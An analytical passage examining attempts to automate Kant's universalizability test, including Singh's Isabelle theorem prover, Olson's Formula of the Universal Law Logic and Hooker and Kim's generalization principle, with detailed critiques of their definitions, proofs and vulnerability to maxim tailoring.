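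The wording of the maxim matters just as much. Ganascia points out that the program can tolerate an individual liar. If Peter lies whenever the truth would lead to a murder, "I" stop trusting Peter but can still trust Paul. Suppose we go beyond Ganascia's program and test Peter's maxim, "lie when asked a question whose true answer would lead to a murder", as a law for everyone. In the story, only "I" face such a question, so only "I" lie, and Peter and Paul remain trustworthy. The lie therefore passes under this maxim, although it fails under the broader maxim "lie when asked a question".

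Ganascia's Kantian maxims have no slot for the circumstance that separates these two, or for the listener. Ganascia explains that for Kant speaking is a public act, while for Constant it is communication with a particular person. The version of the program based on Constant's view therefore records who is listening, and it permits a lie to someone who does not deserve the truth. The Kantian version can't distinguish lying to a murderer from lying to anyone else, so its notation excludes one possible answer before the solver starts.

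Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, also criticizes Ganascia's encoding, but for blurring the difference between justice and ethics. Wright thinks machines should follow duties of justice, which the law can enforce and concern only outward conduct. A contract, for example, depends on things like an offer and its acceptance, and it binds people whatever their reasons for keeping it. A machine that followed only these duties would not need a maxim. But legislators and courts would then choose the descriptions, and the machine would no longer be testing the principle behind an action.

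Kroy's rule, Powers's three designs and Ganascia's program all begin with a maxim, or at least a named act, that somebody has already written. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, complained that many programs in the field have moral answers built in. They later built a more ambitious system, meant to shift the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". It works out an action's effects from a causal model, so nobody has to enter the fact that a particular action amounts to a killing. For duty-based theories, however, a person still has to write a set of "deontological specifications" as input.

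## What does a theorem prover establish when it is given a maxim?

Given a maxim, Singh's system tries to prove that acting on it is obligatory, permissible or prohibited. The system is more general than Ganascia's program because Kant's test is an axiom in it, so nobody has to write a new program for each case. Singh built it for a Harvard bachelor's thesis in May 2022, and a paper for that year's German Conference on Artificial Intelligence followed in July.

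### From a maxim to a prohibition

Singh added about 100 lines of definitions to other people's Isabelle implementation of José Carmo and Andrew Jones's dyadic deontic logic, in which obligations depend on a context. *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent, 2018) translates this logic into higher-order logic, the language Isabelle uses, and proves that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid.

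Sentences in this logic are true or false at possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A context is a set of worlds, and the function ob takes a context and returns everything that is obligatory in it. O{A|B} is true when A is among the things ob returns for B. The function must meet five conditions, one of which is that nothing impossible is obligatory.

Singh's definitions use these worlds. In the table, M is the maxim (C, A, G), s is the person considering it, and A(s) means that s does A.

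| Term | Formula, required at every world | In words |
|---|---|---|
| s wills M | C → A(s) | Whenever the circumstances hold, s does the act |
| M is effective for s | s wills M ↔ G | The goal comes about exactly when s wills the maxim |
| M is not universalizable for s | everyone wills M → M is not effective for s | When everyone wills the maxim, it does not work for s |
| M is well-formed for s | not (C → G), and not (C → A(s)) | The circumstances do not already contain the goal or the act |

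The added axiom is that if M is well-formed for s but not universalizable, M is prohibited for s.

The arrow in the definition of willing a maxim is weaker than the English "if". Benzmüller and colleagues define φ → ψ as "either φ is false or ψ is true", so at any world where a woman has plenty of money, she counts as willing the maxim of lying when short of money, however honest she is. Singh's proofs avoid this by assuming that the maxim's circumstances hold at every world. The definition of willing also omits the maxim's goal, which enters the test only through effectiveness.

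A maxim is effective if the person reaches the goal exactly when he wills the maxim. This does not require one to cause the other. If a man takes a pill for a headache that would have gone away anyway, his maxim is not effective, because he also reaches the goal at worlds where he takes no pill. Olson wanted a logic that captures causation. In it, a person who acts on a maxim wills that the act cause the goal, as in Korsgaard's account of willing an end.

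### Lies and jokes

Some critics of Kant say that his ban on lying would also ban jokes, since people often tell false stories to be funny. Korsgaard replied that a lie has to deceive someone to succeed, while a joke only has to amuse. Singh turned this reply into two proofs. The one that prohibits lying has five premises:

1. m is a maxim with a circumstance, an act and a goal.
2. m is well-formed for every person at every world.
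3. m is a lie, meaning that its act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and its goal requires that someone believe it.
4. If everyone utters a particular falsehood, nobody believes it.
5. The circumstances of m hold at every world.

The proof that permits joking changes only premise 3. The act is still knowingly uttering a falsehood, but the goal no longer requires anyone to believe it.

The intended argument starts from the assumption that everyone wills m. The circumstances hold, so everyone utters the falsehood, and by premise 4 nobody believes it. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, so the goal fails and the axiom prohibits the lie. A joke can still amuse people who do not believe it, so its goal can still be achieved. The same false sentence can therefore be a lie or a joke, and the verdict depends on which goal the programmer enters.

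Singh acknowledges that these definitions are thin. They do not mention humour, so a singer who warms up by repeating a false sentence counts as joking. A prankster who needs a friend to believe for one minute that his car has been stolen counts as lying. A swindler might state his goal as "have the money", which does not mention belief. To classify his maxim as a lie, the programmer would have to add that he gets the money only if somebody believes him.

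Singh's premise 4 is also much weaker than Olson's premise that a single false promise ends all belief in promises, because premise 4 does not apply if even one speaker is honest.

### Badly formed maxims

Singh found that the axiom is inconsistent if it covers every maxim, and so limited it to well-formed ones. An example of a badly formed maxim is "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", which cannot guide anyone because a person in those circumstances is already doing the act.

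A variant of this example shows how the inconsistency can arise. Suppose a man's maxim is to eat breakfast, when he eats breakfast, in order to become invisible. He wills this maxim at every world, since whenever he eats breakfast, he eats breakfast. He never becomes invisible, so the maxim is never effective and is not universalizable. Without the restriction, the axiom would prohibit the maxim, and he would be obligated, given that he is eating breakfast, not to be eating it. No world could satisfy that obligation, and the underlying logic rules out impossible obligations.

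Singh presents the discovery as evidence that automated ethics can help philosophers, who had not discussed this condition. It is a good example of what a prover can contribute, because a human reader would probably never think to test such a silly maxim. However, the formula for the restriction is much stronger than Singh's explanation of it.

The logic defines the arrow so that "not (C → G)" means that C is true and G is false, and "not (C → A(s))" means that C is true and s does not do A. Both have to hold at every world for a maxim to be well-formed. Read literally, then, the definition requires that the circumstances always hold, the goal never comes about and s never does the act.

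If s never does the act, no world exists at which everyone wills the maxim. The statement "when everyone wills the maxim, it does not work for s" is then true only because there are no cases to check, as "every unicorn in this room is asleep" is true when the room has no unicorns. So every well-formed maxim counts as not universalizable, and the axiom prohibits all of them, whatever they are about.

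In one of Singh's own experiments, Nitpick, a program that searches for small counterexamples, confirmed that the axiom does not already follow from the underlying logic. Its counterexample has one world and one person, and in it the circumstances are true while the act and the goal are false. A maxim with no content is thus both well-formed and not universalizable in this counterexample.

The proof about lying has the same problem. Its printed steps cite premises 1, 2 and 5 and the axiom, but not premise 3 (that the maxim is a lie) or premise 4 (about trust). The same steps would prove that any maxim meeting premises 1, 2 and 5 is prohibited, including one about watering the plants.

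Premises 1, 2 and 5 would also prohibit joking, since the proof about joking assumes them too. Yet Isabelle accepted a proof that joking is permissible. Isabelle has not made an error. If a maxim cannot be both prohibited and permissible, the premises about joking must be inconsistent with the axiom, and anything follows from inconsistent premises. The inconsistency probably comes from the definition of a joke. If the programmer writes "the goal does not require belief" as "it is not true at every world that goal → belief", the definition implies that the goal comes about at some world, while well-formedness implies that it never does.

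A weaker condition would fit Singh's explanation better. It would require at least one world where the circumstances hold without the goal, and at least one where they hold without the act. The proof about lying could then follow the intended argument and use premises 3 and 4. But someone would have to check again that the axiom is consistent. Nitpick found a model of Singh's axiom, with one world and two people, but only for the stronger condition. That check also covered only the axiom, so it could not have revealed a conflict with the premises of a particular proof.

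### The murderer at the door

Singh's other application is the lie to the murderer, which Ganascia's Kantian program forbade. In *The Right to Lie* (1986), Korsgaard argued that the Formula of Universal Law permits this lie. The murderer hides his intentions, so he assumes that the householder does not know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would not expect the householder to lie to him, so the lie would still work and the maxim passes. Korsgaard did not extend this argument to a murderer who announces his plans. She thought that the householder should refuse to answer him.

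Singh's proof has six premises:

1. The murderer's maxim is well-formed.
2. The householder's maxim is well-formed.
3. The householder protects the victim only if the murderer believes that the victim is not at home.
4. Anyone who thinks a statement is a lie does not believe it.
5. Suppose everyone wills a maxim. If one person thinks that another believes the maxim's circumstances hold, the first expects the second to do the act.
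6. There is a murderer at the door at every world.

Korsgaard's argument depends on premises 3, 4 and 5, but the proof cites only 1 and 6. Singh explains in a code comment that the proof doesn't use the commonsense premises because they are too weak to generate a prohibition. If so, "permissible" means only that no prohibition could be derived. Nobody has shown that the lie would still fool the murderer in the universalized world.

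Isabelle could prove the householder's lie permissible because the premises again conflict with Singh's axiom. If the premises were merely too weak, Isabelle should have been unable to prove either verdict, since the axiom prohibits maxims that fail the test but does not permit those that pass. Premise 2 and the axiom together prohibit the lie, for the same reason that they prohibit every well-formed maxim, while premises 1 and 6 yield a proof that it is permissible.

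Olson states that a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal law. This makes permission provable, but it also means that a maxim can be permitted because relevant facts are missing. Without the premises about when people believe promises, Olson's logic would permit Karli's false promise to Jan. Olson adds a default that whatever cannot be proved permissible is impermissible, but it doesn't help here, because without those premises there is no contradiction and the maxim counts as permissible.

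The unused premises in the murderer proof matter because philosophers disagree about them. Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, argues that Korsgaard's reasoning works only for the maxim "lie when you believe you are addressing a murderer". If the maxim is simply "lie when you are addressing a murderer", the murderer in the universalized world knows that people in this situation lie. He also knows that the householder is in this situation, because he knows his own intentions. He therefore expects a lie, so the lie doesn't deceive him and the maxim fails the universalizability test.

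Pruss thinks the simpler wording is usually the right one. Someone who wants to learn from wise people values wisdom, and does not especially value learning from whoever they think is wise. Including beliefs in a maxim's circumstances can also make a good maxim fail. Pruss imagines a drug that cures one unpleasant disease but kills people who have another, which even well-trained doctors easily mistake for the first. It is right to prescribe the drug to patients known to have the first disease. But if every doctor prescribed it to patients they *thought* they knew to have that disease, the deaths would cause more unhappiness than the cures relieved, which would defeat the goal of making people happier.

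Singh's system uses both wordings. Its definition of willing matches Pruss's, since the agent acts whenever the circumstances hold, whether or not the agent knows they do. Premise 5 matches Korsgaard's, since the murderer expects a lie only if he thinks the householder believes there is a murderer at the door. If we rewrote premise 5 so that he expects a lie whenever he himself believes there is a murderer at the door, it would support Pruss's argument that the lie fails. But the verdict would still be "permissible", because Singh's proof does not use premise 5.

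Isabelle's list of the facts used in each proof makes these problems visible, but somebody has to read it.

### Eight tests

Singh also used eight tests to compare the system with the underlying logic alone, as a control, and with Kroy's rule about permission.

| Test | Bare logic | Kroy | Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| The axiom adds something to the bare logic | no | yes | yes |
| Obligations apply to everyone alike | no | yes | yes |
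| Obligations never contradict each other | no | no | yes |
| Being obliged to do A and obliged to do B is the same as being obliged to do both | no | no | yes |
| Acts that not everyone could do are prohibited | no | no | yes |
| The system represents maxims | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit conventional acts | no | no | yes |
| It can prohibit natural acts | no | no | yes |
| **Passed** | **0** | **2** | **8** |

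The perfect score is weak evidence because the tests helped shape the system they were supposed to evaluate. Singh checked the system against them while building it, a method called test-driven development. The bare logic fails the first test by definition. The third and fourth tests overlap, since Singh proves that any system that passes the fourth also passes the third. If obligations combine, an obligation to do A and an obligation not to do A would amount to an obligation to do the impossible.

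A more serious gap is that no test checks whether the system permits something harmless, such as buying bread. Three of the tests concern its power to prohibit, which even a system that prohibits every well-formed maxim has. A test with a harmless maxim might have exposed the problem with well-formedness.

### John Doe and a marriage

Singh accepts that the system cannot stop tailoring. Singh says, for example, that the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some ..." passes the test but should be prohibited. The system has no definition of moral relevance that would exclude the name, and Singh leaves that problem to future work.

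In Singh's notation, however, the maxim ought to fail. To see why, we can set aside the well-formedness problem and follow the intended argument about lying. Isabelle requires every expression to have a type, and Singh types the circumstance and the goal as complete sentences, such as "it is raining", which are true or false at a world. Only the act is an open sentence, such as "… runs", which needs a person to complete it.

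"My name is John Doe" therefore works like "it is raining". When Singh universalizes the maxim, each person in turn goes into the act, but the circumstance stays the same:

- Singh's notation gives C → A(p) for every person p. If this man is called John Doe, everyone lies.
- The footnote assumes C(p) → A(p) for every person p. Everyone who is called John Doe lies.

In the first case, everyone lies, whatever their name. By the premise about trust, nobody believes them, so the man gets no easy money and his maxim fails, just as it would without his name in it. In the second case, only the few people named John Doe lie, other people hardly notice, and the maxim passes.

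The notation therefore blocks this kind of tailoring, apparently by accident, but it also makes some good maxims fail the test. "When I am a surgeon, I will cut patients open in order to cure them" fails because everyone in the universalized world operates, including people who are not surgeons, and the patients are not cured. Someone could also get around the block by moving his name from the circumstance into the act. The act "… lies if called John Doe" is true of everyone who either lies or has a different name. Everyone can do this while only the John Does lie, so the maxim passes again.

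If the circumstance were specified for each person, the surgeon's maxim would pass, but the premise about trust would no longer work as intended. That premise applies only when everyone lies. In the lending example, not every borrower made a false promise, so it would not apply, and even the ordinary false promise would pass. Singh would need a more realistic premise about people's tolerance for lying.

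In Singh's other example, a man's maxim is "When I am a man, I will marry a man", with the goal of spending his life with him. Critics of Kant worry that the maxim fails because sexual reproduction would stop if all men married men. Kantians often reply that the correct version is "When I love a man, I will marry him", with the same goal, and that this passes. Singh points out that finding the correct version requires knowing that people generally marry for love, not just because of their partner's gender. The prover cannot supply this knowledge.

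On the practical reading, though, the first version may not fail. The man wants to spend his life with his husband, and he could do so even if nobody had any more children. The critics' objection works only if he, or every rational agent, must also have a further goal, such as the survival of humanity. Without such a goal, the first version did not need to be revised.

The second version is also harder to express in Singh's notation. "Him" refers to the man in the circumstance, and it should refer to a different man for each person who follows the maxim, but Singh's circumstances cannot vary from person to person. If the circumstance is that Tom loves Paul and the act is marrying Paul, then in the universalized world everyone marries Paul.

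## Can a program generalize one person's maxim by itself?

In Singh's notation, a maxim about marrying Paul turns into a law under which everyone marries Paul. Olson's Formula of the Universal Law Logic, published in April 2026, avoids this with a rule that replaces the names in a maxim with variables. The rule turns one person's plan, such as Karli's plan to make Jan a false promise to get money for travel, into a law for everybody. Olson presents the logic on paper, with three written proofs, rather than as running software, but a program could apply the rule because it only rearranges symbols.

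### Causing, willing and acting for a purpose

Olson describes what people do, and why, with four basic expressions:

- Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)) means that Karli makes a false promise to Jan.
- Causes(X, Y) means that doing X, or omitting it, brings about Y.
- Wills(karli, Y) means that Karli aims to make Y true.
- For(X, Y) means that someone does X in order to achieve Y. This is how Olson writes a maxim.

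Philosophers disagree about whether an omission can cause anything. Olson assumes that it can, because failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally.

Six rules connect these expressions:

| Rule | In words |
|---|---|
| R1 | If X causes Y, then whenever X happens, Y is true |
| R2 | Whoever wills Y does not will the opposite of Y |
| R3 | If Y implies Z, whoever wills Y also wills Z |
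| R4 | Nobody can will anything unless certain facts hold, such as being alive |
| R5 | Whoever does X for Y does X and wills Y |
| R6 | If someone does X for Y, X causes Y |

Taken literally, R6 means that nobody ever acts for a purpose and fails. Olson explains it as the weaker claim that a rational person who does X for Y must take X to be a cause of Y. The stronger formula doesn't invalidate the three proofs, because they use it only to work out what Karli wills.

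R3 causes more trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of someone who intends to get drunk and knows that a hangover will follow, but does not thereby intend the hangover. Under R3, this person wills the hangover. Olson defends R3 by arguing that nobody can be committed to a state of affairs and know what it entails without also being committed to what it entails. The proofs would probably still work with the weaker principle that nobody can rationally rely on a means they know will fail.

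R3 is also stronger than it looks, because in standard logic "Y implies Z" is true whenever Z is true. Suppose Karli has no bread and plans to buy some. Since it is true that she has no bread, everything implies it, and by R3 she wills it. She also wills to have bread, which contradicts R2. Once someone enters the fact that she has no bread, the logic forbids her to buy any. It would likewise forbid pursuing any other goal that a person has not yet reached. Adding times to the logic would fix this, since having no bread now is compatible with having some tonight. Olson's three proofs do not depend on this conflict, so they should still hold after the change.

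### From names to variables

To universalize Karli's maxim, the replacement rule goes through three steps:

1. Karli's own name, and every name in her goal, becomes a variable with "every" in front of it. Her goal of having travel money mentions only Karli, so "Karli" becomes "every agent a".
2. Any name that appears only in the act becomes a variable with "some" in front of it, so "Jan" becomes "some agent b".
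3. The rule joins the two halves into a law that whoever wills the goal does the act.

The result is for every a, Wills(a, HasTravelMoney(a)) → for some b, Does(a, falsePromise(b)), which means that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The same variable replaces a name wherever it occurs, so each person wants the money for themselves. Likewise, if Tom's maxim is to marry Paul in order to spend his life with Paul, Paul's name is in the goal as well as the action, so the law is that everyone marries whoever they want to spend their life with.

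The rule automates what people must do by hand under the ban on proper names. *Formulating Maxims* would also exclude dates and times. In a well-known example from the philosopher Allen Wood, the maxim is to make a lying promise to Hildreth Milton Flitcraft on a particular Tuesday in August. Olson's rule replaces the man with "some agent" and the date with "some date", so everyone with the same goal makes a lying promise to somebody on some day, and the maxim is no longer rare.

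However, the law still depends on what the programmer writes as a name. Suppose Karli signs a form so that her son Tom can go on a school trip. If the programmer writes the maxim with Tom's name, it is For(Does(karli, signFormOf(tom)), GoesOnTrip(tom)). The law is that anyone who wants any child to go on the trip signs that child's form. Tom's friends want him to come, so they sign his form too. If the school accepts the forms only as long as no one but parents signs them, it will stop accepting them. Karli's signature then no longer gets Tom on the trip, so her maxim fails.

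The logic also lets the programmer write "childOf(karli)" instead of "tom". Karli is then the only person the maxim names, and the law is that everyone who wants their own child to go signs their own child's form. This law works, so the maxim passes, although Karli signs the same form for the same boy under either description. In a maxim with circumstances, the programmer could have written "when I am his mother". Olson's maxims can't include circumstances, so the relationship is left out unless the programmer builds it into the act and the goal.

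### The false promise, line by line

Olson's proof that Karli's false promise is impermissible uses the three background premises about lending: somebody else wants travel money (B1), a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it (B2), and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones (B3). The proof assumes that Karli wills both her maxim and its universal law, and then looks for a contradiction:

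1. Karli wills her maxim.
2. Karli wills that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
3. Somebody else does want travel money (B1), so the law implies that somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills this too.
4. If somebody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay (B3). By R3, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
5. If nobody believes promises to repay, they do not bring in travel money (B2). By R3, Karli wills that they do not.
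6. Karli's false promise to Jan is one of these promises, so she wills that it not cause her to have travel money.
7. By R2, she does not will that it cause her to have travel money.
8. But she wills her maxim, and by R6 acting on it means that the false promise causes her to have travel money. By R3, she wills that it does.
9. Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, so the maxim is impermissible.

The steps are valid, but lines 2 and 3 are unnecessary. By R5, acting on the maxim includes making the false promise, so Karli already wills that somebody, namely herself, makes one. B3 makes no exception for her, so lines 4 to 9 follow whether or not anyone else wants money, and the proof does not need the universal law.

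This is very different from Kant's argument, in which the lying promise can work until everyone adopts it. In the world that B3 describes, no false promise could work, so Karli's plan would fail even if she were the only one to adopt it. The simplest repair is to weaken B3 so that people believe a person's promises only if nobody *else* makes false ones. Karli's own lie then no longer defeats her plan, and the proof does need lines 2 and 3.

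It would be easier for a program to forbid maxims than to permit them, because forbidding a maxim requires finding only one contradiction, while permitting it requires establishing that there is none. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always establish this for a logic with unrestricted quantifiers, so the program might search forever on a harmless maxim. If the programmer stopped the search after an hour and applied Olson's default, under which whatever the logic cannot prove permissible is impermissible, the harmless maxim would count as forbidden.

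### Murder and never helping

In the second proof, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired over Jan and hold the job securely. Because Jan's name is in the goal, the name becomes "every", which gives the law that whoever wants to be hired over someone, and to hold the job securely, murders that person. Olson adds two facts: murdering a rival secures a job only if nobody murders the murderer, and somebody else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the law, that person murders Karli, so murdering Jan does not get her a secure job. This result depends on the universal law, because without it Karli could murder Jan and not be murdered herself.

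The proof also depends on Jan's name being in the goal. Korsgaard, who gave this example, describes the murderer's purpose simply as securing the job. If we write Karli's goal that way, Jan's name appears only in the act and becomes "some". The law is then that whoever wants to hold a job securely murders somebody. The person who wants Karli's job has to murder someone, but not necessarily Karli. Even if we adjust Olson's two facts to fit the shorter goal, no contradiction follows, and the murder is permissible.

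One could put the missing words back, but it is risky to lengthen a goal until the maxim fails. Korsgaard considers a killer who wants revenge. If his goal were to kill and get away with it, universal revenge killing would threaten that goal. She rejects this solution because we do not know that he cares about getting away with it, and by this reasoning a killer who did not mind the consequences would be doing nothing wrong.

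In the third proof, Karli's maxim is to never help anyone so that she has time for leisure. Olson's facts are that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without someone else's help. Under the universal law nobody helps anybody, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive. But by R4 she must be alive to will anything, so she also wills that she is alive.

Olson supports the second fact with examples of infants and sick people, and adds that we need such help only at some times. But the formula does not specify times, so it implies that Karli needs help now even if she is a healthy adult. Singh's argument about the sleepless mother had a similar weakness.

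Olson sorts duties by the difference between these proofs. If the agent wills both that the act causes the goal and that it doesn't, the contradiction is in conception and the duty is perfect. If the agent wills both that some necessary condition of willing holds and that it doesn't, the contradiction is in the will and the duty is imperfect.

This sorting fails once we add a few obvious facts. Murder victims are not alive, so in the second proof Karli also wills her own death, which is a contradiction in the will. Dead people have no leisure, so in the third proof Karli gets none by never helping, which is a contradiction in conception. Olson's definitions also require only that a contradiction of each kind follows. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so every forbidden maxim satisfies both definitions. A program could sort maxims by the proof it happened to find,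 but a different proof might then reclassify a perfect duty as an imperfect one.

### Helping others for the sake of leisure

Olson draws a strange corollary from the third proof, that Karli must help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. This follows because Olson defines doing X for Y as obligatory if not doing X for Y is impermissible, which reverses the act but keeps the goal. Kant wanted the man who helps nobody to adopt other people's good as an end, but Karli's obligation leaves her with her original selfish goal. Applied to the murder proof, the same definition implies that she must refrain from murdering Jan, and must do so in order to be hired over Jan.

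The corollary can also lead to a conflict. Helping people usually takes time, so the programmer may enter the fact that helping somebody does not cause Karli to have leisure. R6 then makes the maxim of helping for the sake of leisure contradictory, and the maxim is both obligatory and impermissible.

Dropping the goal would leave the more sensible conclusion that Karli must sometimes help others. Barbara Herman and other Kantians reach this conclusion by arguing that if we may not adopt the maxim of never helping, we must adopt its opposite. *Positive duties, maxim realism and the deliberative field* (2017) objects that this argument works only if everyone holds one maxim or the other. People who lived before bulldogs existed had no maxim of sometimes kicking bulldogs or of never kicking them. Even someone thinking about a particular kind of act has more than two options. A person deciding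 whether to turn up for a promised game of chess could adopt the maxim of not breaking promises to play chess, and decide about other promises later.

Karli could likewise reject the maxim of never helping and adopt a narrower one about helping her neighbours, without forming any general policy. In Olson's logic, the step from "never" to "sometimes" is valid only because of how it defines "obligatory", and this objection is a reason to doubt that definition.

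### Narrowing the goal

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to prevent tailoring. But in Olson's universal laws, only people who share the agent's goal act, so a narrow goal shrinks the group just as a narrow circumstance would.

Suppose Karli wants travel money to cross the Gobi by unicycle. With the weaker version of B3, the proof works only if somebody else wants money for the same thing, and there may be nobody who does. In that case the law applies only to Karli, so nobody else makes a false promise on her maxim, Jan believes her, and the maxim passes.

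The replacement rule might help, but only if the programmer represents the desert by a separate name. The same English sentence can be translated as HasMoneyToUnicycleAcross(karli, gobi) or HasMoneyToUnicycleAcrossGobi(karli). In the first formula, the rule replaces "gobi" with a variable, and the law covers everyone who wants to unicycle across anything. In the second, the desert is part of the predicate, the expression for what is true of Karli, and the rule doesn't change predicates. Even if the programmer found every name, a goal described only in general words could still apply to just one person, like the maxim of the left-handed borrower with three sisters.

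The other two proofs are also open to this kind of tailoring. Suppose Karli wants to be hired over Jan, hold the job securely and become the first astronomer in her family. If her only rivals come from families of astronomers, nobody has the same goal with respect to her, so the law does not imply that anyone murders her. The proof about helping is even more fragile, because it needs *everyone* to share Karli's goal. If she refuses to help people so that she has time to carve a chess set, the law still allows anyone with no interest in carving chess sets to help her.

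Olson's original premise B3 stops Karli from tailoring the false promise because it makes her own lie enough to defeat her plan, but then the verdict does not depend on universalization. If the programmer uses the weaker premise instead, the verdict does depend on universalization, but Karli can escape it by narrowing her goal.

Olson's justification for B1 offers a possible answer, which is that Karli can never be completely certain that nobody else shares her pursuits. If that is enough to assume another person with the same goal, it is enough however narrow the goal is. But being unable to rule out such a person is different from knowing that one exists, and the assumption would forbid harmless acts. Suppose Karli goes to a cove at dawn to have it to herself. She can't be certain that nobody else wants the same thing. If somebody does, the law sends that person there at dawn too, and neither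 of them has the cove to themselves. Her maxim fails, although her act is harmless. She can't add "when nobody else is there" to the maxim, because Olson's maxims don't include circumstances.

### Redescribing the act

A programmer can also change the verdict by keeping the goal and describing the act differently. Suppose the maxim describes Karli's act as saying the words "I will repay" to Jan. The universal law is then that everyone who wants travel money says "I will repay" to somebody. All of them might mean it, so the law does not imply that anybody makes a false promise. People can still believe promises, so Karli can get her money and no contradiction follows.

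The programmer might add the fact that Karli makes a false promise when she says these words to Jan. With Olson's original B3, the maxim would then fail, but again only because of Karli's lie. With the weaker version it would still pass, because the other borrowers may be sincere. Universalization gives the right verdict only if the description of the act includes Karli's intention not to repay, so that everyone else has the same intention under the law. Most of us would include it without thinking, but Olson's rules do not specify how a program should choose it over other facts, such as that Karli spoke quietly, in English and on a Monday.

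Olson calls it "a sincere limitation" that the logic assumes someone has specified the maxim properly. "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of Karli murdering Jan, but Olson concedes that under this description her maxim may be classed as permissible. The law would then be that everyone who wants to be hired over a rival destroys some collection of cells. They could do that by slicing an onion, so the law would not require anyone to murder Karli.

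Olson also mentions Oedipus, who knew he was killing a man on the road but not that the man was his father. A program that used only the description Oedipus had in mind would test a maxim about killing a stranger, while one with all the facts could test a maxim about killing a father. Drawing on Herman and O'Neill, Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral intuition and judgment, so the logic may reduce the need for them but not remove it.

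## Does testing the agent's reasons settle the description?

One way to choose among the true descriptions of an action is to ask why the agent did it. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim built a test for machines on this idea in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). They start from the view that an action differs from mere behaviour because the agent has reasons for it. A hiccup has only causes, they explain in a later article, *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, but someone who holds his breath to stop the hiccups also has a reason. On this view, the test should apply to the description that states the agent's reasons. The borrower in the lending example turned forty on the day he lied, but he did not lie because of it, so his birthday does not belong in his maxim.

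### From reasons to a rule

On this view, someone who acts for certain reasons has decided to act whenever those reasons hold. Hooker and Kim therefore write an action as a conditional rule, C ⇒ A, which they call an action plan. C lists the conditions the agent takes as sufficient reason, and A is the act. An action plan is close to a maxim, but it has no separate part for the goal, so a thief's wish for a new watch is one of his conditions. Unlike the circumstances in Singh's notation, the conditions can vary from person to person.

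Hooker and Kim assume that if certain reasons justify an act for one person, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. From this they derive the generalization principle: an agent must be rational in believing that his reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting as he does. For an agent a, the formula is

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

The formula inside the outer brackets describes a world in which a's reasons hold, a does the act, and everyone has adopted the same plan. P means that this world is physically possible, and ◇ means that a can rationally believe that it is. If a cannot rationally believe this, the plan is unethical.

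In their main example, a man sees watches in an open case, with no guard or camera nearby, and steals one. The test goes as follows:

1. His conditions are that he would like a new watch and that he can get away with stealing one. His act is to steal it.
2. Suppose that everyone who meets both conditions steals a watch.
3. Shops would put their watches under glass and install security systems.
4. The man could then no longer get away with it, so one of his own reasons would no longer hold.
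5. He cannot rationally believe that his reasons are consistent with everyone's acting on them, so the theft is unethical.

This goes beyond Korsgaard's practical reading, which concerns only the goal. A plan can fail if any of its conditions would no longer hold, even one that few people would call a goal, such as not getting caught.

### What the data decide

Hooker and Kim later worked with Thomas Donaldson of the Wharton School and used the formula to separate the ethical part of the test from the empirical part. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021), a programmer puts a plan's conditions and act into the formula to produce a test proposition, which must be true if the plan is ethical. Ethical theory explains why an ethical plan requires the proposition to be true, and researchers use data to check whether it is. For the theft, Kim and colleagues suggest asking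 shop owners how they would react if stealing were widespread. For a plan to use an ambulance's siren whenever it saves time, researchers could find out whether drivers would start to ignore sirens. A program could generate the propositions, mostly by substitution, and machine learning could help evaluate them.

The division is meant to stop machines from learning what is right by copying what people do. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to talk from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist messages, and it replied with racist messages of its own. Kim and colleagues propose that data about people settle only questions of fact.

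These facts are hard to establish, because nobody has observed a world in which everyone steals watches. A survey of shop owners would collect only predictions about their own behaviour. The formula's requirement is also far too weak to support the verdict against theft. It is physically possible for one careless shop to leave its watches in an open case, however many thieves there are. The thief can rationally believe this, so his plan should pass.

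Kim and colleagues also rely on this weak sense of "possible" in an example where a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian while another car follows closely. They hold that braking does not conflict with the other driver's plans, because it is possible to avoid a collision, even if that is improbable. If a bare possibility is enough to permit the braking, it should also be enough to permit the theft. To condemn the theft, the formula would have to require that the thief's reasons would *probably* still hold, and someone would have to decide how probable is enough.

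Even a better formula would need a plan to work on, and neither ethical theory nor a survey of shop owners supplies one.

### Finding the real reasons

Hooker and Kim set three requirements for the conditions in a plan. The conditions must be jointly sufficient, so that the agent acts whenever they all hold. Each must be necessary, so that the agent would not necessarily act without it. The plan must also be maximal, or as general as it can be while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. Unlike Olson, they allow circumstances in the plan and rely on maximality to prevent tailoring.

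They illustrate this with an ambulance driver who uses his siren because heavy traffic is making him late for an appointment with his boss. If his plan covered only such appointments, it would pass, since they are too rare for the misuse to provoke a crackdown. But if he would also use the siren when he was late to collect his children from day care because the engine would not start, his real conditions are more general: it is important to be on time, he will be late without the siren, and he can get away with using it. If every ambulance driver acted on that plan, the city would start to monitor them, so the plan fails.

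The day-care check also works on the birthday borrower. If he would make the same false promise a day later, his birthday is not a necessary condition. Without it, his plan covers every needy borrower and fails the universalizability test. The check also keeps conditions that matter, such as a free table for someone who goes to Joe's restaurant at six. He would not go without one, so the condition stays in his plan and the harmless dinner passes. This improves on banning names or demanding the most general description.

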